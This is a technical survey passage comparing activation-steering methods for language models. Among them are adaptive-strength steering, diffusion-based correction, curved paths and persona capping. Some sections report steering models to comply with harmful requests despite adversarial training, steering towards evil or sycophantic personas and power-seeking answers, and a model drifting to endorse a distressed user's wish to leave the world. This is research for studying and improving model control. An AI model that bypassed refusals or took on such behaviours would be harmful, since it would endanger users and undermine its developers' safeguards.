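Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with CAA at strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, which steers only as far as a classifier boundary. They tested six models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven datasets required a single answer token: MMLU, spam detection in text messages, and five sets of two-option questions about behaviours such as refusal and a preference for immediate rewards.

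Their measure, Steering Performance Impact (SPI), is the net share of unwanted answers that steering corrects. If steering reduces the number of wanted answers, SPI is negative, and its size is the net share of wanted answers lost. For example, raising wanted answers from 40% to 70% gives an SPI of 0.5, and lowering them from 40% to 20% gives −0.5.

On these tasks, IDS had the best average rank of the four (1.67), followed by MERA (1.93), CAA with α = 1.5 (2.52), and CAA with α = 1 (3.07). Averaged over the six models, SPI was 0.38 for IDS, 0.32 for MERA, and 0.20 and 0.15 for the two CAA strengths.

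In three further tests, GPT-4.1 judged open-ended answers of up to 150 tokens. The targets were behaviours that a developer would normally want to prevent: inventing information, short-sighted reasoning and complying with harmful requests. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | SPI, invention | SPI, short-sightedness | SPI, compliance | Perplexity, invention | Perplexity, short-sightedness | Perplexity, compliance |
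|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| CAA, α = 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| CAA, α = 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

IDS had the best average rank for control, 1.39, and ranked first or second in all 18 combinations of model and task. On perplexity it ranked third of the four methods, behind both versions of CAA. The differences in perplexity were small compared with MERA's collapse on the compliance task, where it answered one request with little more than repetitions of the word "Here".

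That collapse is weak evidence about how MERA performs as designed. MERA needs a limit that suits the task, but Vogels and colleagues calibrated it only on the spam dataset and used the same limit everywhere. They also replaced MERA's trained probe with the difference of means.

The two CAA rows support using an adaptive strength. Raising α from 1 to 1.5 cut SPI on the compliance task from 0.73 to 0.05 for Llama-3.2-1B, but increased it on the short-sightedness task from 0.17 to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. With one set of settings, IDS reached 0.63 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

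### Where plain CAA did as well

On the compliance task, CAA at α = 1 corrected more answers than IDS on three of the six models and produced text with lower perplexity on all six. When a fixed strength already suits the task, IDS can improve little on it.

IDS sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, where the target was a correct answer. Its SPI was −0.49 on Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.28 on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, so the larger model lost about half of the questions it had been getting right. CAA barely changed either model's accuracy, with SPIs between −0.03 and 0.07. IDS may have done worse because it pushes activations that are already inside the region, including on questions the model would have answered correctly. Correct answers in dozens of subjects may also share no single direction. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, since MERA lost as much as IDS on the larger Qwen model but not on the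 smaller one.

IDS also applied more steering than CAA. On Gemma-2-2B, CAA at α = 1 had an average strength of 0.08 over layers and tokens, which implies that it steered only about one in twelve of the positions counted.

| Task, Gemma-2-2B | Average strength, IDS | Average strength, CAA | SPI, IDS | SPI, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Invention | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
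| Compliance | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

IDS's lead over CAA shrinks as its average strength approaches CAA's, which suggests that some of the gain comes from steering more strongly rather than from distributing the steering better. This evidence covers only one model and three tasks, and the same strength can have different effects at different layers. A fairer comparison would tune CAA's strength and layers until its perplexity matched IDS's, then compare SPI.

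### Changing the settings

Vogels and colleagues varied the settings of IDS on Gemma-2-2B across five datasets and report similar results on Gemma-2-9B. Control was best and most stable when PCA kept 30% to 42% of the variance. They attribute the decline above 42% to distances becoming unreliable in many dimensions. The growing room along v, calculated above, would also make control worse.

Raising the F1 cutoff above about 0.8 reduced control because few layers then qualified. Loosening the distance threshold slightly improved control, as expected if a looser threshold permits more steering. The 95% limit therefore reduces control a little. These tests measured SPI but not perplexity, so they don't show how much coherence the limit preserves.

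### A radius set by the nearest class centre

A cheaper limit needs only the mean of each group. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use one in MARS, a method that makes models refuse harmful images and videos. MARS takes its refusal direction d from text prompts alone. Image activations tend to point along this direction whether the image is safe or not, so MARS first subtracts the average activation for a set of randomly coloured images. If the corrected activation h_c still has a positive component along d, MARS moves it in that direction by

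$$r=\min\big(\lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{acc}}\rVert,\ \lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert\big)$$

where μ_acc and μ_ref are the mean activations for text prompts that the model accepts and refuses. Otherwise it makes no edit.

D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around the activation a trust region, and argue that moves within it stay in the space that the training data cover. This is reasonable for an activation near one of the centres, because by the triangle inequality the move can at most double its distance to the nearest centre.

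The argument fails for an activation far from both centres, because the radius is large. Suppose the acceptance centre is at (−1,0) and the refusal centre is at (1,0). An activation at (0.5,0) moves by 0.5 and lands exactly on the refusal centre. An activation at (1,10) moves by 10 to (11,10), which is about 14 from the nearest centre. MARS therefore makes its largest edits on the least familiar inputs, whereas COBRAS does the opposite. The size of the positive component doesn't affect the step, so an activation that barely passes the test still gets the full step.

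The results were still good on most models. D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption safe and harmful images, and tested for side effects with MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images.

| Model | Harmful images refused (%) | Safe images refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
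| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

With steering, Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost 12.6 points on MMMU, so a low refusal rate on one kind of harmless input did not guarantee that steering would preserve performance on another.

It is hard to tell how much the radius contributed, because the main ablation removes the choice of layer, the correction for images and the test for a positive component, but keeps the radius throughout. The correction for images clearly matters, since Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without it and 7.3% with it.

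### A cap on the change in next-token probabilities

Both IDS and MARS limit where the activation goes. One can instead limit what the edit does to the output, which requires no reference set of activations. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, P, and with steering, P_α:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\alpha)=\sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{P_\alpha(z)}$$

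The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, with vectors built from successes and failures on similar past tasks. They try a fixed list of strengths and take the largest one that keeps the divergence below a threshold.

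They adapted this from an earlier rule that uses the same quantity in nearly the opposite way. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compare the unsteered model with one steered at α = 2, looking only at the most likely tokens, and set the strength at each step to

$$\alpha_i=\min\big(\text{KL}(\tilde p_i\,\|\,\tilde p_i^{\,\text{steered}}),\ 2\big)$$

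The rule steers strongly when this divergence is large, because the text does not yet have the wanted property, and hardly at all when it is small, because steering has little left to change.

The three-word example from the first section, with "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic", illustrates the difference. The table assumes a cap of 0.4, candidate strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, and no restriction to the most likely tokens.

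| Unsteered probabilities | KL at α = 0.5 | KL at α = 1 | KL at α = 2 | α under the cap | α under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 1.87 | 1 | 1.87 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.71 | 0.5 | 1.71 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the model already outputs "ecstatic" 90% of the time. The cap allows full strength because the edit hardly changes the output, while the 2024 rule reduces steering to almost zero. The two methods have nearly the same effect on a single token, but adding a large vector can also affect later tokens through the key-value cache, which neither calculation accounts for.

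Scalena and colleagues tested their rule on Mistral 7B, steering it towards another language and towards unsafe or informal answers at the same time. In most cases the rule gave the best balance of control and fluency. The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, once the answer had begun in the new language. Steering only the first token was not enough to keep the model in that language. When they tried this with Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

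Zhao and colleagues report gains over unsteered models. For Qwen3-8B, their method raised the average score over four sets of tasks from 30.6 to 36.3, while ordinary CAA lowered it to 22.8. Their method also builds a new vector for each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. Testing the candidate strengths takes about 130 milliseconds, nearly twice the 71 milliseconds it takes the model to process the prompt. IDS calculates its strength from a formula without running the model again.

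A cap on output change limits steering most where the model is confidently wrong, which may be where it most needs correcting. If the model assigns 95% probability to a myth, a cap of 0.1 keeps that probability above about 79%, however good the steering vector is. IDS allows a large change in output as long as the activation ends up near the target group.

Nor does limiting the length of an edit limit its effect on the output. *SteerCheck* (2026) explains this with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in each direction. For a small edit,

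$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,v^\top F v$$

Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so one may barely change the output while the other changes it greatly. *SteerCheck* therefore compares steering directions at equal KL divergence on neutral prompts rather than at equal length.

Small changes also accumulate over a reply. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the divergence over a whole answer as the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so 0.1 per token adds up to 15 over 150 tokens. Its method tries to increase a reward minus a penalty proportional to that total, so it allows a large change if the benefit is large enough. Zhao and colleagues appear to choose their strength once, before the model starts writing, since they measure no extra delay during generation. If so, their cap doesn't restrict later tokens.

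### Taking the direction from the model's own fine-tuning data

IDS works with any steering vector, and a better one might produce the wanted behaviour with a smaller edit. Genesis Steering, from Bodin and colleagues, calculates the usual difference of means but takes its examples from the data the developers used to fine-tune the model. For refusal, these are harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

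Their argument for this choice rests on two assumptions about the activations that the fine-tuning data produce:

1. The density is elliptical: it depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean.
2. A flat boundary separates refusals from compliant answers perfectly, and the direction u at right angles to it is one of the ellipse's principal axes.

Under these assumptions, every refusal activation has an equally likely mirror image across the axis, and so does every compliant one. Averaging each group therefore cancels everything except the component along u. Both means lie on the axis, so their difference points along u, which is the shortest way to the boundary. A move at an angle of θ to u has to be 1/cos θ times as long, or twice as long at 60 degrees.

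The second assumption is demanding because the boundary need not line up with a principal axis. Without this assumption, the difference of means generally does not give the shortest move to the boundary in ordinary distance. It still gives the shortest move in Mahalanobis distance, because it tilts towards directions in which the data vary more. That is arguably the better property if the aim is to cross the boundary without an unusual shift. Under either distance, the result covers how to reach the boundary but does not establish how far beyond it one can safely go.

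The experiments don't support the idea that a model's own training data are special for building steering vectors. Bodin and colleagues built vectors from seven safety datasets and tested each at many strengths. They measured steerability, the share of prompts that a vector can flip between refusal and compliance at some strength without producing degenerate text. Tülu-3-8B was fine-tuned on three of the datasets and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as far as anyone knows, on none.

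| Dataset | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Steerability, Tülu | Steerability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three datasets used in its fine-tuning beat the other four by an average of 0.07. On Llama, which was not fine-tuned on them, the lead was 0.09. The CoCoNot examples that Tülu's developers left out worked as well as the ones they included. Much of the gap comes from Do-Not-Answer, and without it the lead on Tülu falls to about 0.01. A more likely explanation than fine-tuning is that some datasets contrast refusal and compliance more cleanly, whichever model is steered.

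Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to recover suitable examples with membership inference, which estimates from a model's output probabilities whether it trained on a given text. Vectors from the 128 highest-scoring examples each of refusal and compliance did about 0.01 better than vectors from random examples on Tülu, but 0.06 to 0.45 worse on Llama. On Llama, the selection shifted the refusal and compliance examples by different amounts, which turned the vector away from the difference it was meant to capture.

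Steerability counts a prompt as a success if any tested strength works, so someone still has to find that strength. With a vector built from all the data, Tülu typically switched to refusing at a strength of 1 on prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and at a strength of 5 on ordinary harmless instructions. A genesis vector could supply the direction for IDS, which would then choose the strength for each prompt.

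## Moving unusual activations back towards natural ones

IDS and the caps on output change preserve the quality of the text by limiting the edit, which can leave the wanted behaviour weak. Two alternatives are to apply the full edit and then move the activation back towards natural ones, or to steer along a path that keeps activations natural. Both assume that the output gets worse because activations leave the natural region.

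### How Generative Latent Prior works

Generative Latent Prior (GLP), the correction network from Luo and colleagues, is a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into examples like those in their training data. GLP learns from the billion web-page activations described earlier, which come from the middle layer of a Llama model. It handles each token's activation separately and needs no labels.

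Training starts by rescaling the activations so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. For each activation z₀, the procedure draws a random noise vector ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

The network takes the mixture and t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, GLP starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t reaches 0.

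Steering uses only the later part of this process:

1. Add αv to the activation as usual.
2. Rescale the result in the same way as the training data.
3. Mix it with fresh noise at a chosen starting level. At 0.5, the mixture is half activation and half noise.
4. Remove the noise in about 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

The noise hides the finer details of the steered activation, and GLP replaces them with details typical of natural activations. The GLP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself.

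### What the noise level erases

The starting noise level sets the size of the correction. At 0, GLP would return the steered activation unchanged, and at 1 it would ignore that activation and generate a random natural one. A simple case shows what happens in between. Suppose that natural activations are Gaussian and the network has learned them perfectly. Along a principal axis on which they have standard deviation σ, the share of a shift that survives the correction is on average

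$$\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\sigma^2+t^2}}$$

| Natural standard deviation | Kept at t = 0.2 | Kept at t = 0.5 | Kept at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% | 24% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 60% |

At 0.5, the correction removes nearly all of a shift in directions where natural activations hardly vary, and keeps most of it in directions where they vary a lot. This is useful if the damage from steering lies in the low-variation directions and the concept lies in the high-variation ones. But if the steering vector points in a low-variation direction, the correction undoes most of the steering.

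The same formula applies to information from the prompt. If an unusual topic appears as a small value in a low-variance direction, GLP keeps about a tenth of that value and adds random variation. Less information may be lost in practice, because real activations aren't Gaussian and a trained network can recover some hidden details from the rest of the activation. Luo and colleagues used only a level of 0.5 in their steering experiments, so the best level is unknown.

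### How close GLP comes to real activations

Luo and colleagues compared GLP with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They measured the Fréchet distance between 50,000 real activations and 50,000 artificial ones:

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two groups, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices. Even two samples of real activations differ slightly by chance, which sets a lower bound.

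| Language model | Lower bound | GLP | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama-8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

GLP generated its activations from noise, while the autoencoders had the easier task of reconstructing real ones. Even so, GLP's lead on the larger model is small, and much of the gap to real activations remains. The Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances. A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the two clusters in the earlier example would score 0, even though it would place samples in the empty space between them.

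In a second test, Luo and colleagues measured more directly what the correction erases. They took unsteered activations from ordinary web text, added noise at level 0.5, removed it with GLP, and let Llama-8B continue from the result. The model's cross-entropy rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-8B, whose activations GLP had not trained on, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. GLP therefore preserves most of what the model needs to predict ordinary text, though the average could hide larger losses on rare prompts.

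### Stronger steering at the same fluency

The correction improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent in three kinds of steering. For each kind, Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength with and without GLP, then compared how much of the concept appeared at a given level of fluency.

For sentiment, they steered Llama-8B with a difference of means on 1,000 text openings. GLP improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment. At equal fluency, plain steering continued "as a young child," by repeating that the speaker was a very good student, while GLP produced a coherent sentence about a story. For an opening about government plans, plain steering produced a number with a long string of zeros, while GLP wrote about a 1,000 km railway line, which is more fluent but not obviously positive.

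The test on **features** used 500 random directions from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description of the text that activates it. Corrected answers matched the descriptions better at similar fluency, but some were still poor. For example, when asked to solve a cubic equation while being steered towards proper nouns and dates, the corrected model invented a history of a "supercomputer equation". Fluency scores at the settings compared were only 0.56 out of 2 without GLP and 0.65 with it.

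The researchers steered the instruction-tuned Llama towards evil, sycophantic and fact-inventing personas, and GLP improved the trade-off for all three. Steering towards evil at a strength of 3 with the correction was as fluent as steering at a strength of 2 without it, with both scoring 34 out of 100, and the correction preserved the evil persona.

Larger GLPs worked better. Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on Llama-1B activations and fitted the training loss as

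$$L(C)=0.52+435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

where C is the amount of computation. Each 60-fold increase in C halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. Sentiment steering improved as the loss fell. These steering scores cover only strengths at which the added vector is at least as long as the average activation, where GLP helps most. With gentler steering there is less damage to repair, but the added noise still replaces some of the activation's detail.

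GLP also takes as input the activation of only one token and, in the main experiments, from only one layer, so it can't be used to check whether an activation fits the rest of the sentence. It doesn't receive the activation from before the edit either. Luo and colleagues suggest adding this as a second input, which could reduce the loss of information. *UniSteer* (2026) instead gives a similar network a written description of the wanted activations. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the steer-then-correct procedure to models of protein sequences.

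Luo and colleagues also propose using GLP as a detector. If GLP predicts the noise in an activation badly, the activation is probably unusual. A system could then correct only the activations that need it.

### Following the curve of natural activations

If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight edit between two points on the curve can leave it along the way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages form a loop in calendar order.

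Manifold Steering reduces the activations to 64 principal components and fits a smooth curve through each day's average. To steer from Monday to Thursday, it replaces the activation with successive points along the curve, passing Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear steering follows the straight line between the Monday and Thursday averages. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the middle of that line would be 0.78 from the circle, in a region where no day's activations lie.

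Wurgaft and colleagues measure how natural the resulting outputs are. They average the model's unsteered next-token probabilities for each answer and fit a second curve, M, through these averages. The difference between two sets of probabilities p and q is their Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d_{BC}(p,q)=-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

It is 0 when p and q are identical. Suppose that an unsteered "Monday" answer gives Monday 80% and each neighbouring day 10%. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.46 away from it. The score for a steering path adds up the distance from each output γ(t) to the nearest point on M:

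$$E_{BC}=\int_0^1 d_{BC}(\gamma(t),M)\,dt$$

A lower score means more natural outputs.

| Task | Manifold Steering | Linear steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

With linear steering, probability often jumped between distant answers, and unrelated tokens sometimes became likelier than any answer in the set. Linear steering and steering along the curve share the same endpoints, so they differ only in between. The curve therefore has no advantage for someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday", but it matters for intermediate strengths, such as making a model somewhat more formal.

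They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the activation curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 on weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 on ages. This is stronger evidence that the curve affects the model's behavior, because the search aimed only at natural outputs. However, the search was limited to 32 principal components of the natural activations, which may have helped the paths follow the curve.

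Weekdays and ages have a known order, and the model's next token shows the position in that order. Refusal and sycophancy have neither property, so nobody can fit this kind of curve to them directly.

### Learning the path without labels

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled answers and a known order. The method trains an encoder, a network that maps each activation to a point in a new space, so that the distance between two points matches the difference between the model's outputs. It then searches for the shortest path between two activations, measured by this distance. It still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

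They compared the learned path with a straight line and with their own rerun of the labelled curve, using the instruction-tuned Llama.

| Task | E_BC, straight line | E_BC, labelled curve | E_BC, learned path | Final probability of target, straight line or labelled curve (%) | Final probability of target, learned path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9 | 20.2 |
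| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8 | 46.7 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8 | 78.5 |

The learned path moved the model further towards the target on every task. It made the model's outputs more natural on weekdays and months, but less natural on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute the worse scores partly to a weakness of E_BC, which can also be low when steering fails, because an edit that barely affects the model leaves its outputs natural.

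The comparison is also uneven. They replaced all 4,096 coordinates for the learned path, but only the 64 principal components for the straight line and the labelled curve, where they kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Versions of the encoder confined to 64 components produced paths that steered no better than the straight line. Much of the stronger effect may therefore come from replacing the whole activation, which would also discard whatever else it contained about the prompt. Testing a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would help settle this.

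The rerun also casts doubt on the labelled curve. Its large advantage in the original experiments almost vanished, and on weekdays it scored nearly the same as the straight line. The change of model or the way of inserting the activations could explain this, but the benefit evidently depends on such details.

### Curved steering from ordinary contrastive data

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits kernel PCA to ordinary contrastive data, so it needs neither an ordered concept nor a list of answers. Ordinary PCA finds straight directions. Kernel PCA in effect first adds products of coordinates as extra coordinates, which can flatten a curve. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line when x² and y² are the coordinates.

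For each generated token, the method maps the activation into this new space, moves it by α from the unwanted group's mean towards the wanted group's, and approximately maps it back. It then restores the residual, the part of the original activation that the mapping could not represent. This protects details that GLP might overwrite, but preserves any damage already in the residual.

Raval and colleagues first tested four behaviours with two-option questions. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour.

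| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Results for tone in open-ended answers were mixed. On a 100-point scale, linear steering raised Llama's rudeness by 85.7 points, while Curveball raised it by 26.1. On Phi, linear steering raised rudeness by 61 points and Curveball raised it by 100.

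The evidence that Curveball keeps activations natural comes from artificial data. Raval and colleagues placed points on patches of spheres and controlled how curved the patches were. On the most curved patches, Curveball strayed about a third as far from the data as linear steering did. The language-model comparison measures how strongly a behaviour appears, so it doesn't show whether the text stayed more coherent.

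### Keeping one value within its usual range

GLP and the curved methods change every activation they are applied to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold along one direction. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, explains that constant steering towards the Assistant could reduce harmful answers but might also harm the model's abilities.

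The direction v, the Assistant Axis, is the mean activation for a model's default responses minus the mean for responses in which it plays characters such as a ghost or a bard. The rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, v has length 1, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 10, an activation at 7 moves up to 10 and one at 12 stays where it is. This is the same kind of edit as MERA's, which moves an activation just far enough to reach a boundary. MERA sets its boundary from the model's errors, while capping uses the distribution of natural positions.

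To set τ, Lu and colleagues recorded positions along the axis for 912,000 responses, some in the default persona and some in character. They tried four percentiles and chose the 25th. They report that the average default response lies at about this percentile, so the cap probably also adjusts many ordinary responses slightly. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

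Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

They also replayed long conversations in which the model had drifted away from the Assistant persona without anyone trying to attack it. In one, Llama came to endorse a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

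The usual range depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's average default activation in 31 languages along the English axis. Only the English average was above the English threshold. A cap with that threshold would therefore shift the model's typical state in the other 30 languages. The shift would be largest in languages with little text on the web.

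Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without applying the cap, so its effect on the answers is unknown. The cap might even help, since models are often less safe in such languages. A separate threshold for each language would be easy to compute but would not correct the direction of the axis, which also varies by language. The cosine similarity between the English axis and one built from another language's own responses ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

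## Whether distance from natural activations predicts harm

GLP and the curved paths are based on an argument about training. A model's later layers learn only from the activations that its earlier layers produce. Strong steering creates activations unlike any of those, so the later layers process them poorly and the text gets worse. If this argument is right, distance from natural activations should predict harm.

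Xu and colleagues assume that distance from natural activations predicts harm. They fit only the effect of steering strength, so evidence for the link has to come from other work.

### Steered activations match no prompt

There is a proof that steering takes activations somewhere that text cannot. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, showed that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that any prompt could produce. They compare a steered activation r̃ with the natural activation r′ of some candidate prompt:

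$$g(\Theta)=\lVert r'(\Theta)-\tilde r(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

Here Θ stands for the model's weights, and g is 0 only if the two activations are identical. For transformers built from smooth functions, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. A single setting of the weights where g is above zero rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. Earlier work had shown that this kind of result still holds after a finite amount of training, so it extends from random weights to trained models.

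The proof covers three kinds of steering vector. The argument above applies directly to a random vector. It also applies to a difference of means, as in CAA, because that is a smooth function of the weights. The third kind is a vector chosen to turn one prompt's activation into another's at a particular token, and the match would then almost surely fail at the next token.

For the difference of means, the proof assumes that no position has the same token in every example of a contrastive set. Taken literally, this assumption is false for most chat models, because their prompts all begin with the same formatting tokens. The conclusion very likely still holds, because the proof needs only one suitable setting of the weights.

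Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for three small models, using a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector on ten prompts each. Their algorithm searches the whole vocabulary for a token that reproduces the activation at the first position, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered activations.

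They then took the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. In most cases this recovered the exact original prompt, even at high steering strengths. So a steered activation was usually still closer to its own prompt's activation than to those of the alternatives.

Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, as it does when steered against refusal. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the two methods produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

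Successfully steering a model into complying with harmful requests is poor evidence that a prompt would do the same, which matters for anyone who uses steering to judge how easily users could misuse a model. One version of Llama-3-8B had been through latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile changes in its activations. Forcing its reply to begin with "Here" never made it comply with a harmful request, but steering did 91% of the time.

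### A tiny edit also misses every prompt

The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from natural ones. A model with a finite vocabulary has a countable set of possible prompts, and each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position. A steered activation can miss all of these and still be very close to one. Similarly, adding a random amount to 3 almost surely gives a number that isn't whole, whether the amount is near 0.000001 or near 400.

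The theorem therefore applies equally to an edit too small to change any word and to one that reduces the output to gibberish. It would also apply to the output of a perfect correction network. Even if GLP had learned the natural distribution exactly, its activations would not coincide with those of any prompt, because it adds random noise.

The set of prompts also includes random strings of tokens, whose activations may be far from anything in a reference set of web pages. Being reachable by a prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for an activation to be typical. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations come to those of real prompts, which a distance-based method would need to measure. The theorem also does not cover rounding, though real models store numbers with limited precision. In a test with weights rounded to 4 bits, the searches still found no match.

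### How later layers respond to an unusual activation

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers tend to pull a disturbed activation back towards one of them, so small errors tend not to grow from layer to layer. The paper's hypothesis is that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. On this account, a short edit near a boundary can change the answer more than a long edit that stays inside a basin.

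The direction of an edit can matter much more than its length. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how abruptly a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector, and calls the directions with the most abrupt response "sharp". Removing the sharp part of a vector typically shortened it by less than 3% and turned it by less than about 13 degrees, but cut the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4 and by as much as a factor of 12. Steering along the sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

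Ordinary distance would barely distinguish the vector with its sharp part from the vector without it. Mahalanobis distance might do better if natural activations hardly vary in the sharp directions. But sharpness is a property of the later layers, so a sharp direction need not be one in which natural activations hardly vary.

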